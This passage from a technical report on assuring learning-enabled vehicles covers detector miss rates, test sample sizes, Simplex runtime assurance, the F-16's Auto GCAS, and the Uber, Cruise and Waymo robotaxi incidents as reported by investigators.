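The limit makes the vehicle about 200 times safer without any change to the detector. A perfect detector, with no misses and no false alarms, would give a failure rate of 10⁻⁸, and the vehicle with the limit is already within a factor of 2.5 of that. Making the detector more sensitive then raises the failure rate, because false alarms have become the largest risk. Without the limit, the same change would have cut the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. With these numbers, the change lowers the failure rate only if more than about 3.6% of misses end in failure,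 so choosing the best setting for the detector requires knowing *c*.

A miss rate of 5% is optimistic compared with results on the image benchmarks. If the miss rate is 50%, the failure rate of the design without the limit rises tenfold to 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, while that of the design with the limit rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The false alarm rate is also optimistic. At 20 images a second, one false alarm in 100 hours is one in 7.2 million images. Yet only about 1 alarm in 106 is real, because dangerous novelties are rare. With the more sensitive detector, it is about 1 in 1,000. The false alarms are harmless if the fallback starts automatically. If a person has to start it, and has learned from a hundred false alarms to ignore one alarm in ten, then *b* becomes 0.1 and the second term alone is 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly twice the failure rate of the vehicle without the limit.

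### What the formula assumes

The formula is true by definition as long as each probability refers to the circumstances in which it applies, with *c* referring to the novelties that the detector missed and *b* to the moments when it raised a correct alarm. Engineers usually measure these probabilities separately, in ordinary tests, and multiply them as if they were independent, which can be wrong for several reasons.

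The event that triggers the alarm may also damage the fallback. Suppose that one dangerous novelty in a hundred, such as heavy icing, also disables a sensor that the fallback needs. Then *b* is about 0.01 instead of 10⁻⁴, and the failure rate of the vehicle with the limit rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ to nearly 10⁻⁶. On the X-15-3, an arcing motor disturbed the flight computer, the instruments and the controller together.

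The detector and the limit may also miss the same faults. If both use the same sensor, the limit will not catch the faults that the detector misses, and *c* for those faults is much higher than in a test with random faults. False alarms can also cluster. The F-15's limiter tripped needlessly when pilots flew aggressively, which is when an unexpected change of controller does the most harm, so a value of *b*′ measured in calm flight would be too low.

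The formula leaves out timing. An alarm that comes too late to prevent the failure has to count as a miss. On the long tasks, the learning robot monitor missed 21% of failures if any alarm before the end of the run counts, but 52% if only early alarms count. The 21% figure is for the 20 runs after each change. In a system that learns, *m* and *a* also change with time, because the monitor updates itself or the component it watches adapts to the fault and hides it.

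The formula also leaves out failures on familiar data, which even a perfect novelty detector would not catch. These failures need their own term, which may be the largest for a system that rarely encounters novelty.

### How much testing a miss rate needs

Suppose a detector catches every one of *n* independent dangerous examples. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5%:

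(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *m*) ≈ 3/*m*

This gives 59 examples for *m* = 0.05 and about 3,000 for *m* = 0.001. A single miss raises the requirement for *m* = 0.05 from 59 to 93.

The number of samples needed grows further when the true rate is close to the claimed one. In *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems*, Cox, Coutino and colleagues (2023) simulated a radar in which 0.8% of detections were false and a monitor that had to confirm, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 1.8%. The monitor needed about 800 detections, although 3/*m* would suggest 167. It needed more partly because some detections were false, and partly because it had to infer which ones from how smoothly the target appeared to move. Cox and colleagues say that an estimate from fewer samples would be desirable in a real application.

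The 59 examples have to be independent, and sixty images from one patch of fog are closer to one example than to sixty. If dangerous novelties occur once in 10,000 hours, one vehicle would have to run continuously for 590,000 hours, or 67 years, to encounter 59 of them. A fleet would need less time, but vehicles in the same storm also provide something like one example. Testers therefore stage the events, which makes the result depend on the events they choose.

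*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error as a sum over all inputs, each weighted by its probability in use. These probabilities are called the operational profile. The result is the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure in safety engineering, and it holds only for that profile. Suppose a detector misses 1% of dangerous fog scenes and 40% of dangerous snow scenes. If 95% of the dangerous scenes are foggy and the rest are snowy, it misses about 3% overall. If the fleet moves north and half of the dangerous scenes are snowy, the same detector misses about 20%.

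No test sample can include conditions that nobody foresaw. Suppose the tests cover the kinds of event that make up 90% of dangerous novelties, and they show that the detector misses fewer than 5% of those. It may still miss all of the remaining 10%, so the tests support only an overall miss rate below 14.5%. More tests of the same kinds can never bring this bound below 10%. Statisticians can estimate the missing share, because the probability that the next event is of a new kind is roughly the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If 10 of 200 recorded events were the only one of their kind, the estimate is 5%. This method requires a record of natural events and assumes that the world stays the same.

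Collecting enough examples is also harder when a detector updates itself. The robot monitor changed after every run, so it could never have collected 59 examples in one state.

Testing the tolerance is usually easier. Supporting *c* = 10⁻³ at the same confidence takes about 3,000 injected faults without a failure. At NASA's rate of 40 simulated hardovers for a 20-second F-15 manoeuvre, 3,000 runs would cover 75 manoeuvres. Runs of the same manoeuvre are not independent either, so the number needed would be higher, but a simulator can supply them. The tester still has to choose which bad commands to inject, but there are far fewer commands a network can send than situations it can meet.

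## A verified backup behind a monitor

Injecting faults shows that a system survives the particular bad commands a tester chose. Designers can support a broader claim with runtime assurance, which pairs the unverified learning component with a fallback controller simple enough to verify. A monitor switches control to the verified fallback before the system crosses a safety limit. The F-15's return to conventional control was a switch of this kind.

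The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. It consists of a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. The architecture suits online learning well because learning keeps changing the controller, as repeated software updates would.

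*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers need not do the same job. The backup for a delivery drone only has to keep the drone from hitting anything, not find the address. ASTM International describes a similar arrangement in F3269, a standard practice from 2017 (revised in 2021) for aircraft with functions too complex to certify by ordinary means.

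### When to switch

Suppose a learning controller is flying a drone low over fields, descending at 20 metres per second. The backup can stop a descent by accelerating upwards at 10 metres per second squared. An object slowing at a rate *b* from a speed *w* travels *w*²/(2*b*) before it stops, so the backup needs 20 metres. If the monitor starts the handover only when the drone is 20 metres up, the drone will crash, because the handover takes time and the learner is still flying during it.

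Let the monitor check the height ten times a second, and let a handover take up to 0.4 seconds. Up to τ = 0.5 seconds can then pass between a check that the drone passes and the moment the backup takes over. In that time the learner may do the worst thing it can, which is to accelerate the drone downwards at *a* = 5 metres per second squared. The sensors may also be wrong by up to *e* = 3 metres in height and *f* = 1 metre per second in speed. The monitor should leave the learner in control only while

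measured height > *e* + (*w* + *f*)τ + *a*τ²/2 + (*w* + *f* + *a*τ)²/(2*b*)

The second and third terms are the height lost before the backup takes over, and the last is the height the backup then needs.

| Allowance | Height at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|
| Backup's own stopping distance | 20.0 m |
| Plus delay | 35.9 m |
| Plus delay and sensor error | 41.7 m |

If the drone passes a check, the backup can recover it at any point in the next half-second, whatever the learner does. The next check comes a tenth of a second later. If the drone passes again, the same guarantee holds for the half-second after that check. If it fails, the handover finishes within the half-second covered by the previous check, so the backup starts from a state it can handle. Once the drone passes its first check, the backup can therefore always recover it.

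Few real vehicles allow such a short formula. Designers can instead work out in advance the set of states from which the backup can recover, or the monitor can calculate in service which states the vehicle might reach next. The second method is called real-time reachability. Its calculation must finish within a fixed time budget, and that time is part of τ, so a more exact calculation that takes longer could force an earlier switch.

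### What still needs proof

Nothing in the inequality depends on what the learner has learned. The value of *a* comes from the drone's motors and weight, which limit any controller. The learner could therefore change after every flight without undermining the argument, which gets round the FAA's difficulty that nobody can qualify each version. The burden of proof falls on the other parts instead:

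| Part | Claim that needs evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Sensor errors stay within *e* and *f*, and each check finishes on time |
| Backup | It achieves *b* from every state in which it might take over, in wind and with a full load |
| Switch | It completes a handover within 0.4 seconds, even if the learner's computer has crashed |
| Return | The learner gets control back only with enough margin, and in a condition fit to fly |

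The return to normal operation is easy to neglect. If the learner regained control at 42 metres, it could lose control again within a second, and rapid switching between two controllers can destabilise a vehicle that either could fly safely alone. Designers can require a greater height for the return, say 60 metres, and a minimum time under the backup, called a dwell time.

While the backup is flying, the learner's commands have no effect. If the learner keeps updating as though they did, it will learn that the controls do not work, just as the aircraft controller with the dead sensor did. It should either stop learning or learn from the backup's commands. If wrong learning caused the dangerous descent, switching to the backup does not correct it, and it will still be there when the learner takes over again. The system therefore also needs fault removal, such as restoring a saved version.

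Starting from a proof about the learned component leads to a similar design. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, divide a system into parts and give each a contract stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions. For neural networks that advise drones on avoiding other aircraft, they proved such guarantees in 177 regions of the input space. In 125 of them the network always gives the right advice, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular kind of wrong advice. The proofs do not cover inputs outside these regions, so they propose guards that watch for such inputs and trigger a fail-safe action. Components that do not change need checking only once, at design time, but they suggest verifying adaptive ones while the system runs.

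### The F-16's ground collision system

The most instructive system of this kind in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its rules and escape manoeuvre are fixed, and the unverified controller it monitors is the pilot. Auto GCAS does not learn, but it provides evidence about monitors and backups, and about how people tolerate them.

The U.S. Air Force wanted an automatic ground collision avoidance system because pilots kept flying working aircraft into the ground. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, attribute a quarter of the fighters the service lost over forty years to such accidents. More training did not help, and earlier systems only gave warnings. The warnings had to sound early enough for a pilot to react, so they often sounded needlessly, and pilots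 learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed them because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious.

An automatic system reacts faster than a pilot, so it can wait until the pilot could no longer avoid the crash. Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately began its escape manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. It also scans a digital map of the terrain ahead, usually in a fan shape, divides the area into strips across the flight path and takes the highest point in each to form a terrain profile. If the predicted escape path touches this profile, the system flies the manoeuvre. As with the drone, the system switches to the backup when the backup is about to lose the space it needs to avoid a collision.

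A 2018 accident shows how little time there may be to act. An F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, crashed after its pilot lost consciousness in a steep dive. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the pilot stopped controlling the aircraft about 3,500 feet above the ground, while it was descending at 38,500 feet per minute, or about 640 feet per second. At that dive angle, no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet, which left just under two seconds to begin one. The pilot did not pull back on the stick until about a second before impact. The report does not discuss Auto GCAS, so the crash cannot be counted as a miss by that system.

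### Why avoiding collisions comes last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements for Auto GCAS in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive if an attempt to prevent a collision might damage the aircraft or interfere with the mission.

The system's purpose comes last because pilots turn off an automatic system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody, according to the FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction*. A needless pull-up could also distract or disorient the pilot. The Air Force's team decided early on that the system had to be "nuisance free", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that the engineers used a recovery system that the pilot triggers to find out what pilots regard as a nuisance.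 Presumably, the height at which a pilot triggers a recovery shows how close to the ground the pilot considers too close.

The drone's monitor does the opposite, switching to the backup whenever it cannot show that the backup would still work after another half-second. Auto GCAS does nothing when in doubt, which makes sense because a trained pilot nearly always avoids the ground unaided. There is not yet the same reason to trust a learning controller. The difference may soon matter in practice, since the Air Force has begun testing F-16s modified so that AI agents can fly them, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. Auto GCAS's trajectory prediction would work the same way whoever was flying, but its ranking of requirements and its criteria for a nuisance came from human pilots.

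The designers also limited how much of the system needed the most rigorous evidence. The part that flies the escape manoeuvre has to meet flight-safety standards and run on redundant computers. Other parts, such as the terrain scan, can run on computers without a backup, because integrity monitors in the flight control system check their health before allowing a recovery. On older F-16s with analogue flight control, the team put new digital processors into spare slots and added the processors' commands to the pilot's, upstream of the existing circuits. The circuits that keep the aircraft stable did not change, so the earlier evidence for them remained useful.

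### Saves and misses

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. Before it entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet, according to DefenceTalk, so it has already saved more people than forecast. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student woke in time to pull harder.

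The miss rate is harder to estimate. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions, which would mean a miss rate of 2%. Service experience is too short to confirm that. Even if the system had never missed, 12 successes in 12 attempts would show only that the miss rate is below about 22%, at 95% confidence. Supporting 2% would take about 150 successes without a miss. The 98% must therefore rest mainly on tests and analysis. Griffin and colleagues report that flight tests showed the system could prevent every past F-16 ground collision that occurred with the landing gear up, but the designers already knew about those accidents.

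Counting the saves also does not measure how often the system pulls up needlessly. The number of needless pull-ups matters as much as the number of misses because the system ranks avoiding interference above preventing collisions.

### A robot that learns behind a switch

Neither the F-16 nor its pilot's protector learns in the sense that matters here, but the four-legged robot in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) does. Researchers trained a walking controller in simulation, then ran it on a real robot with a speed command of 0.35 metres per second, very different from the one used in training. They compared the unchanged controller, one that kept learning on the robot without protection, and one that kept learning behind a Simplex switch with a backup they call the teacher. Each learning run was 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes of walking.

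Without the switch, nothing guaranteed the robot's safety while it learned. Adding the switch made learning safer, steadier and faster, because the learner picked up safe behaviour from the teacher. The team turned the teacher off in the 20th episode to check that the learner had absorbed this behaviour. This was a good test, because a learner that relied permanently on the backup would have looked equally safe with the teacher on. But even if the robot never fell, 20 episodes would show only that it falls in fewer than about 14% of episodes.

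*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* later put learning-based components behind the switch in two systems. Each system needed a separately designed switching rule, so evidence for one system's rule does not apply to another's.

Frequent interventions can cancel the benefit of learning. Suppose the learning drone makes six deliveries an hour and a conventional controller would make five. The drone loses a quarter of a delivery at each intervention, because it has to climb, wait and start its approach again. Four interventions an hour would remove its advantage. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a needless switch on about one check in 9,000 would be enough to do this.

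### Deciding what to give up

The switching rule guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold. Suppose a damaged rotor limits the backup's upward acceleration to 6 metres per second squared instead of 10. The monitor still switches at 42 metres, but the drone now needs 60 metres to stop, so it hits the ground.

The designers could have planned for this by specifying a weaker assumption and a matching new limit. If the backup manages only 6, the drone must stay above 60 metres during such descents. It can no longer fly low, but it is still guaranteed not to hit the ground. If the damage gets worse, the system could abandon the delivery, then the return flight, and finally the drone itself by landing in an empty field. A specification for this kind of graceful degradation states, at each level, which assumption has failed and which guarantees remain.

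In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) automate part of this work. They start with specifications in GR(1), a restricted logical language from which a computer can build a controller that is correct by construction. Such a specification requires the controller to meet certain guarantees as long as certain assumptions about the environment hold. Once an assumption fails, the controller may do anything without violating the specification.

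Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares a communication channel between two devices. It has to satisfy four guarantees:

- If device 1 requests access, it eventually gets it.
- If device 2 requests access, it eventually gets it.
- Nobody gets access while the arbiter is locked.
- The devices never have access at the same time.

These conflict if the lock can stay on for ever, because a waiting device must then both get access and not get it. The original specification avoids the conflict by assuming that the lock is never on. Then, in service, somebody turns it on. Georgescu and colleagues compare several repairs:

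| New assumption | Guarantees kept |
|---|---|
| None | Three, since the arbiter may now ignore the lock |
| The lock is never on while a device has access | All four |
| The lock always comes off eventually | All four |

An earlier repair method stopped at the first solution it found, which was to drop both the assumption and the guarantee about the lock. The new method learns weaker versions of the assumptions and guarantees, and searches among several workable repairs. It gives priority to repairs that stay close to the original intent, keep critical guarantees and handle further surprises better. In the case studies, it found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

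This result is less reassuring for vehicles than it sounds, because most of their safety guarantees have deadlines. The arbiter meets its guarantees partly because "eventually" sets no deadline. If a device had to get access within a second, eventually releasing the lock would not be enough, and the arbiter would have to give up one of its guarantees. The method also starts from a violation that has already occurred, so something else has to keep the system safe in the meantime. A Simplex backup could do that, provided its own assumptions still held.

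The algorithm also doesn't determine who decides which guarantees are critical. Its formulas don't distinguish a lock that protects a file from one that protects a technician's hands. Someone has to mark the critical guarantees beforehand, and in a certified product the regulator has to accept that choice. For Auto GCAS, the designers fixed the order of priorities and the pilot kept an override. In a vehicle with nobody on board, the order has to be complete before release.

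It also has to cover more than collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that earlier work mostly protects the vehicle itself, by avoiding collisions or keeping it on the road. The framework also checks whether the vehicle could still complete the rest of its mission after a command, including reaching checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within the remaining budget. A drone that repeatedly climbs to safety may not have enough battery left to get home.

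### Damage, shared sensors and needless switches

The F-15 tests raised the hardest objection to runtime assurance, which is that a backup verified on a healthy vehicle may not suit a damaged one. One reply is to provide several backups. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) covers Simplex designs with several candidate controllers. While the system is in service, its method constructs the region of states that each controller can safely bring under control. Trombetta's *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests* studies a version of ground collision avoidance with more than one escape path. Having several backups helps only if at least one suits the damage, and nobody can guarantee that for unforeseen damage.

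The monitor also has to account for what the backup can still do. If it estimates this in flight, the part of the system that was supposed to be verified now includes a component that learns. A partial solution is to let the estimate lower the assumed performance but never raise it above the design value. An estimate of 6 metres per second squared would make the drone switch earlier, while an estimate of 15 would change nothing. A wrong estimate could then cause unnecessary switches, but it could never make the monitor switch later than it would under the original rule.

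Shared sensors are probably a more common weakness. If the drone's height sensor freezes at 300 metres, the error soon exceeds the 3 metres in the rule, and the monitor never switches to the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running copies of the same software does little against design faults, which all the copies share. The usual remedy is to use different algorithms or sensors. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019), a survey of self-driving systems, gives the example of reconstructing a scene with either stereo cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It also describes voting rules that accept a reading only if enough sources agree.

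Making a backup different from the main system costs money, and the two usually still share some components. In January 2026 Taiwan lost an F-16V of an older type that does not yet have Auto GCAS. Chin (2026), in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems*, reports that the pilot had mentioned a software anomaly and seemed disoriented. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the missing system, because Auto GCAS depends on data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails. Integrity monitors can detect such a failure and keep the system from acting on bad data, but the aircraft then has no ground protection when it already has other problems.

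A cautious switch can cancel the benefit of learning, but some of the caution is avoidable. Cutting the total delay from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds would lower the drone's switching height from 42 to 31.5 metres without changing the learner or the backup. Better sensors would lower it further.

Other designs let the backup and the learner share information. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, in which limited communication from the safe controller to the complex one reduces unnecessary fallbacks, and extends this cooperation to perception. Sending information only to the learner does not weaken the safety argument, which never relied on the learner. If the backup also uses what the learner perceives, the designers have to show that wrong information from the learner cannot make the backup unsafe. Otherwise, the vehicle's safety depends on the learner again.

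## Driverless cars: false alarms and fallbacks that caused harm

Driverless cars run what the FAA calls learned AI, not learning AI. Engineers retrain the neural networks between releases and send each new version to the fleet, so the cars do not learn while they drive. But like learning systems, the cars depend on imperfect detectors and on fallbacks, and thousands of them have driven in public traffic. Their crashes and stoppages show what happens when a detector errs or a fallback starts in the wrong circumstances.

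### Uber in Tempe: a pause to avoid false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software's view of the pedestrian kept changing:

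| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
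| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough, from about 350 feet away. The fault was in the prediction software, which calculated an object's path from its past positions but discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, the software had no speed for the object and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

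The "unknown" label worked as a crude novelty detector, since it marked objects that fitted none of the familiar classes. But the software assumed unknown objects were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so correctly labelling an object as unknown made the car less cautious.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. It defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking above 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then held off braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for a way round. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

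The pause used up five-sixths of the remaining time. After it, the software could brake hard only if braking within its limits would prevent the collision. Because it was too late for that, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the death. The software defined an emergency as a situation that permitted braking could not resolve, so without the pause it would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. The rule against braking just to soften a collision and the limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the emergency began. Immediate braking within the limits on force and build-up would have reduced the impact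 speed only to about 35 mph, because the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force. The faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash would have reduced it to about 23 mph.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. With its system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the expected impact, only slightly before Uber's software detected the emergency, but it braked hard at once.

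The remaining fallback was the operator, who was looking down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn. Even an attentive driver typically needs about a second or more to react, so the alert came too late to help.

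Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not blame these on needless braking, but needless braking makes such collisions more likely.

After the crash, Uber shortened the pause in stages and then removed it. It also changed the software to brake to soften a collision as well as to prevent one, keep an object's past positions when its classification changed, and allow for people crossing the road anywhere. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with 45 mph before,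 so the result may not hold on faster roads.

### Cruise in San Francisco: a fallback that moved the car

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with a California regulator. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

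| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because the trapped pedestrian resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
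| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel rotations triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that to avoid the pedestrian, the car had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when the pedestrian landed in its lane. The car commanded braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman stresses that an immediate response would have avoided it. These positions are compatible because the car had to command braking as soon as the pedestrian landed. The dragging is easier to judge because nothing forced the car to move again.

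The car detected the collision but misidentified where on its body it had happened. The software inferred the location from the objects it had tracked just before impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response.

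The car should have made an emergency stop after its frontal impact with a person, but it wrongly detected a side impact, after which it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, so it should still have stayed where it was. Instead it moved, because its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

The software's failure to identify what the car had hit did no harm at this stage, because after a collision Cruise's software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a person. This default was much safer than Uber's.

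Wheel-speed monitoring finally stopped the car by detecting a mismatch between the car's motion and its wheels' rotation, which the lidar could not measure. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The monitoring still took about four seconds from the start of the pull-over to trigger a stop, and the car took another three to come to rest.

### What verifying the pull-over would have required

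The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite its name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. He suggests that Cruise's design may have been a reaction to criticism of its cars for blocking traffic. The right choice depends on what has happened:

| Situation | Car pulls over | Car stays still |
|---|---|---|
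| Light contact, nobody close | Clears the lane | Blocks the lane until someone helps |
| Person under the car | Drags the person | Waits for rescuers |

Blocking a lane is far less harmful than dragging someone, so the car should have moved only with strong evidence that nobody was underneath. Koopman proposes that the software should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone under the car, before the car moves. A wide-angle camera on Cruise's car showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

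Verification would also have had to give the fallback wrong information, because a test that always gave the pull-over the correct impact location would have missed this accident. The software sorted impacts into front, rear, left and right, so pairing each true location with each reported one gives 16 combinations, 12 of them wrong. Testing each combination with a correct and an incorrect map makes 32 cases, and repeating those with a person in each position the sensors cannot see would still be manageable in simulation.

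Ordinary tests would also have overstated how well this fallback works, because a collision tends to impair the tracking it needs. A person touching the car is often too close for its roof sensors to detect.

The last requirement is that, if a fallback relies on people, the evidence for it must include how well they perform in a real emergency. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and remote staff connected a few seconds later. Koopman argues for a brief wait so that staff can assess the scene. Ten seconds would probably have been enough for them to see that the car had run someone over, though the car would have blocked a lane for that time. But staff can also make mistakes. Cruise first rated the crash as minor because its remote staff had described it that way. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that the staff did.

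### Cruise's repair, and the opposite error

NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, recorded a recall of 950 Cruise vehicles because the software might wrongly try to move to the roadside after a crash. According to the recall notice, this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise's remedy was a software update.

Cruise kept its other cars running after the accident, although they could have made the same mistake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. When a fallback causes harm, fault removal should start with suspending that fallback across the fleet, without waiting for a repair.

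In 2024 Cruise filed a recall for the opposite problem, unexpected braking when other road users were following closely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Cruise provided data showing that software updates had greatly reduced the problem. The updates changed perception, prediction and planning, according to a separate NHTSA notice. Needless stops can therefore be dangerous too, and stopping whenever in doubt would not have solved Cruise's problem.

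### Waymo in San Francisco: too many cars asking for help

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote staff as a fallback. When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it sends a question to Waymo's "fleet response" team (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) reports about 70 operators, in the United States and the Philippines. They advise the software but do not drive the car. Their advice can be wrong. The Blasting News article reports an NTSB finding that one operator told a car to pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing.

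On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, which added to the congestion.

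In this case, the cars correctly detected that the lights were out. The original fault was in the power supply, and asking for confirmation is a cautious response for one car on a quiet street. Waymo says the procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. It caused trouble when many cars used it at once.

An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 600 cars are driving in the blacked-out area and each reaches a dark signal every two minutes. Twenty staff take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If one crossing in ten leads to a request, about 30 arrive each minute and the staff keep up. If that rate doubles to one in five, up to 60 arrive each minute and a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 200 cars, a third of the fleet, are standing still. Each then waits about five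 minutes for an answer.

Waymo's explanation of the delays is plausible, but the 7,000 crossings are hard to interpret because Waymo doesn't say how many cars waited or for how long. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported cars freezing mid-ride across the city, with videos of several stopped in the middle of the street. Waymo blames the congestion mainly on the power cut. That may be right, since drivers everywhere faced the same dark signals, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

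Some robotaxis also blocked others, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. In the example above, staff who answered requests in the order they arrived could get to the car at the front of a jam only after dealing with the cars it was blocking.

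Waymo suspended the service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This is a better remedy for excessive alarms than Uber's pause, because it gives the software extra evidence about whether the signal is out. It still removes some human checks, and how much that reduces safety depends on how often staff used to overrule the cars. Waymo did not include this in its account.

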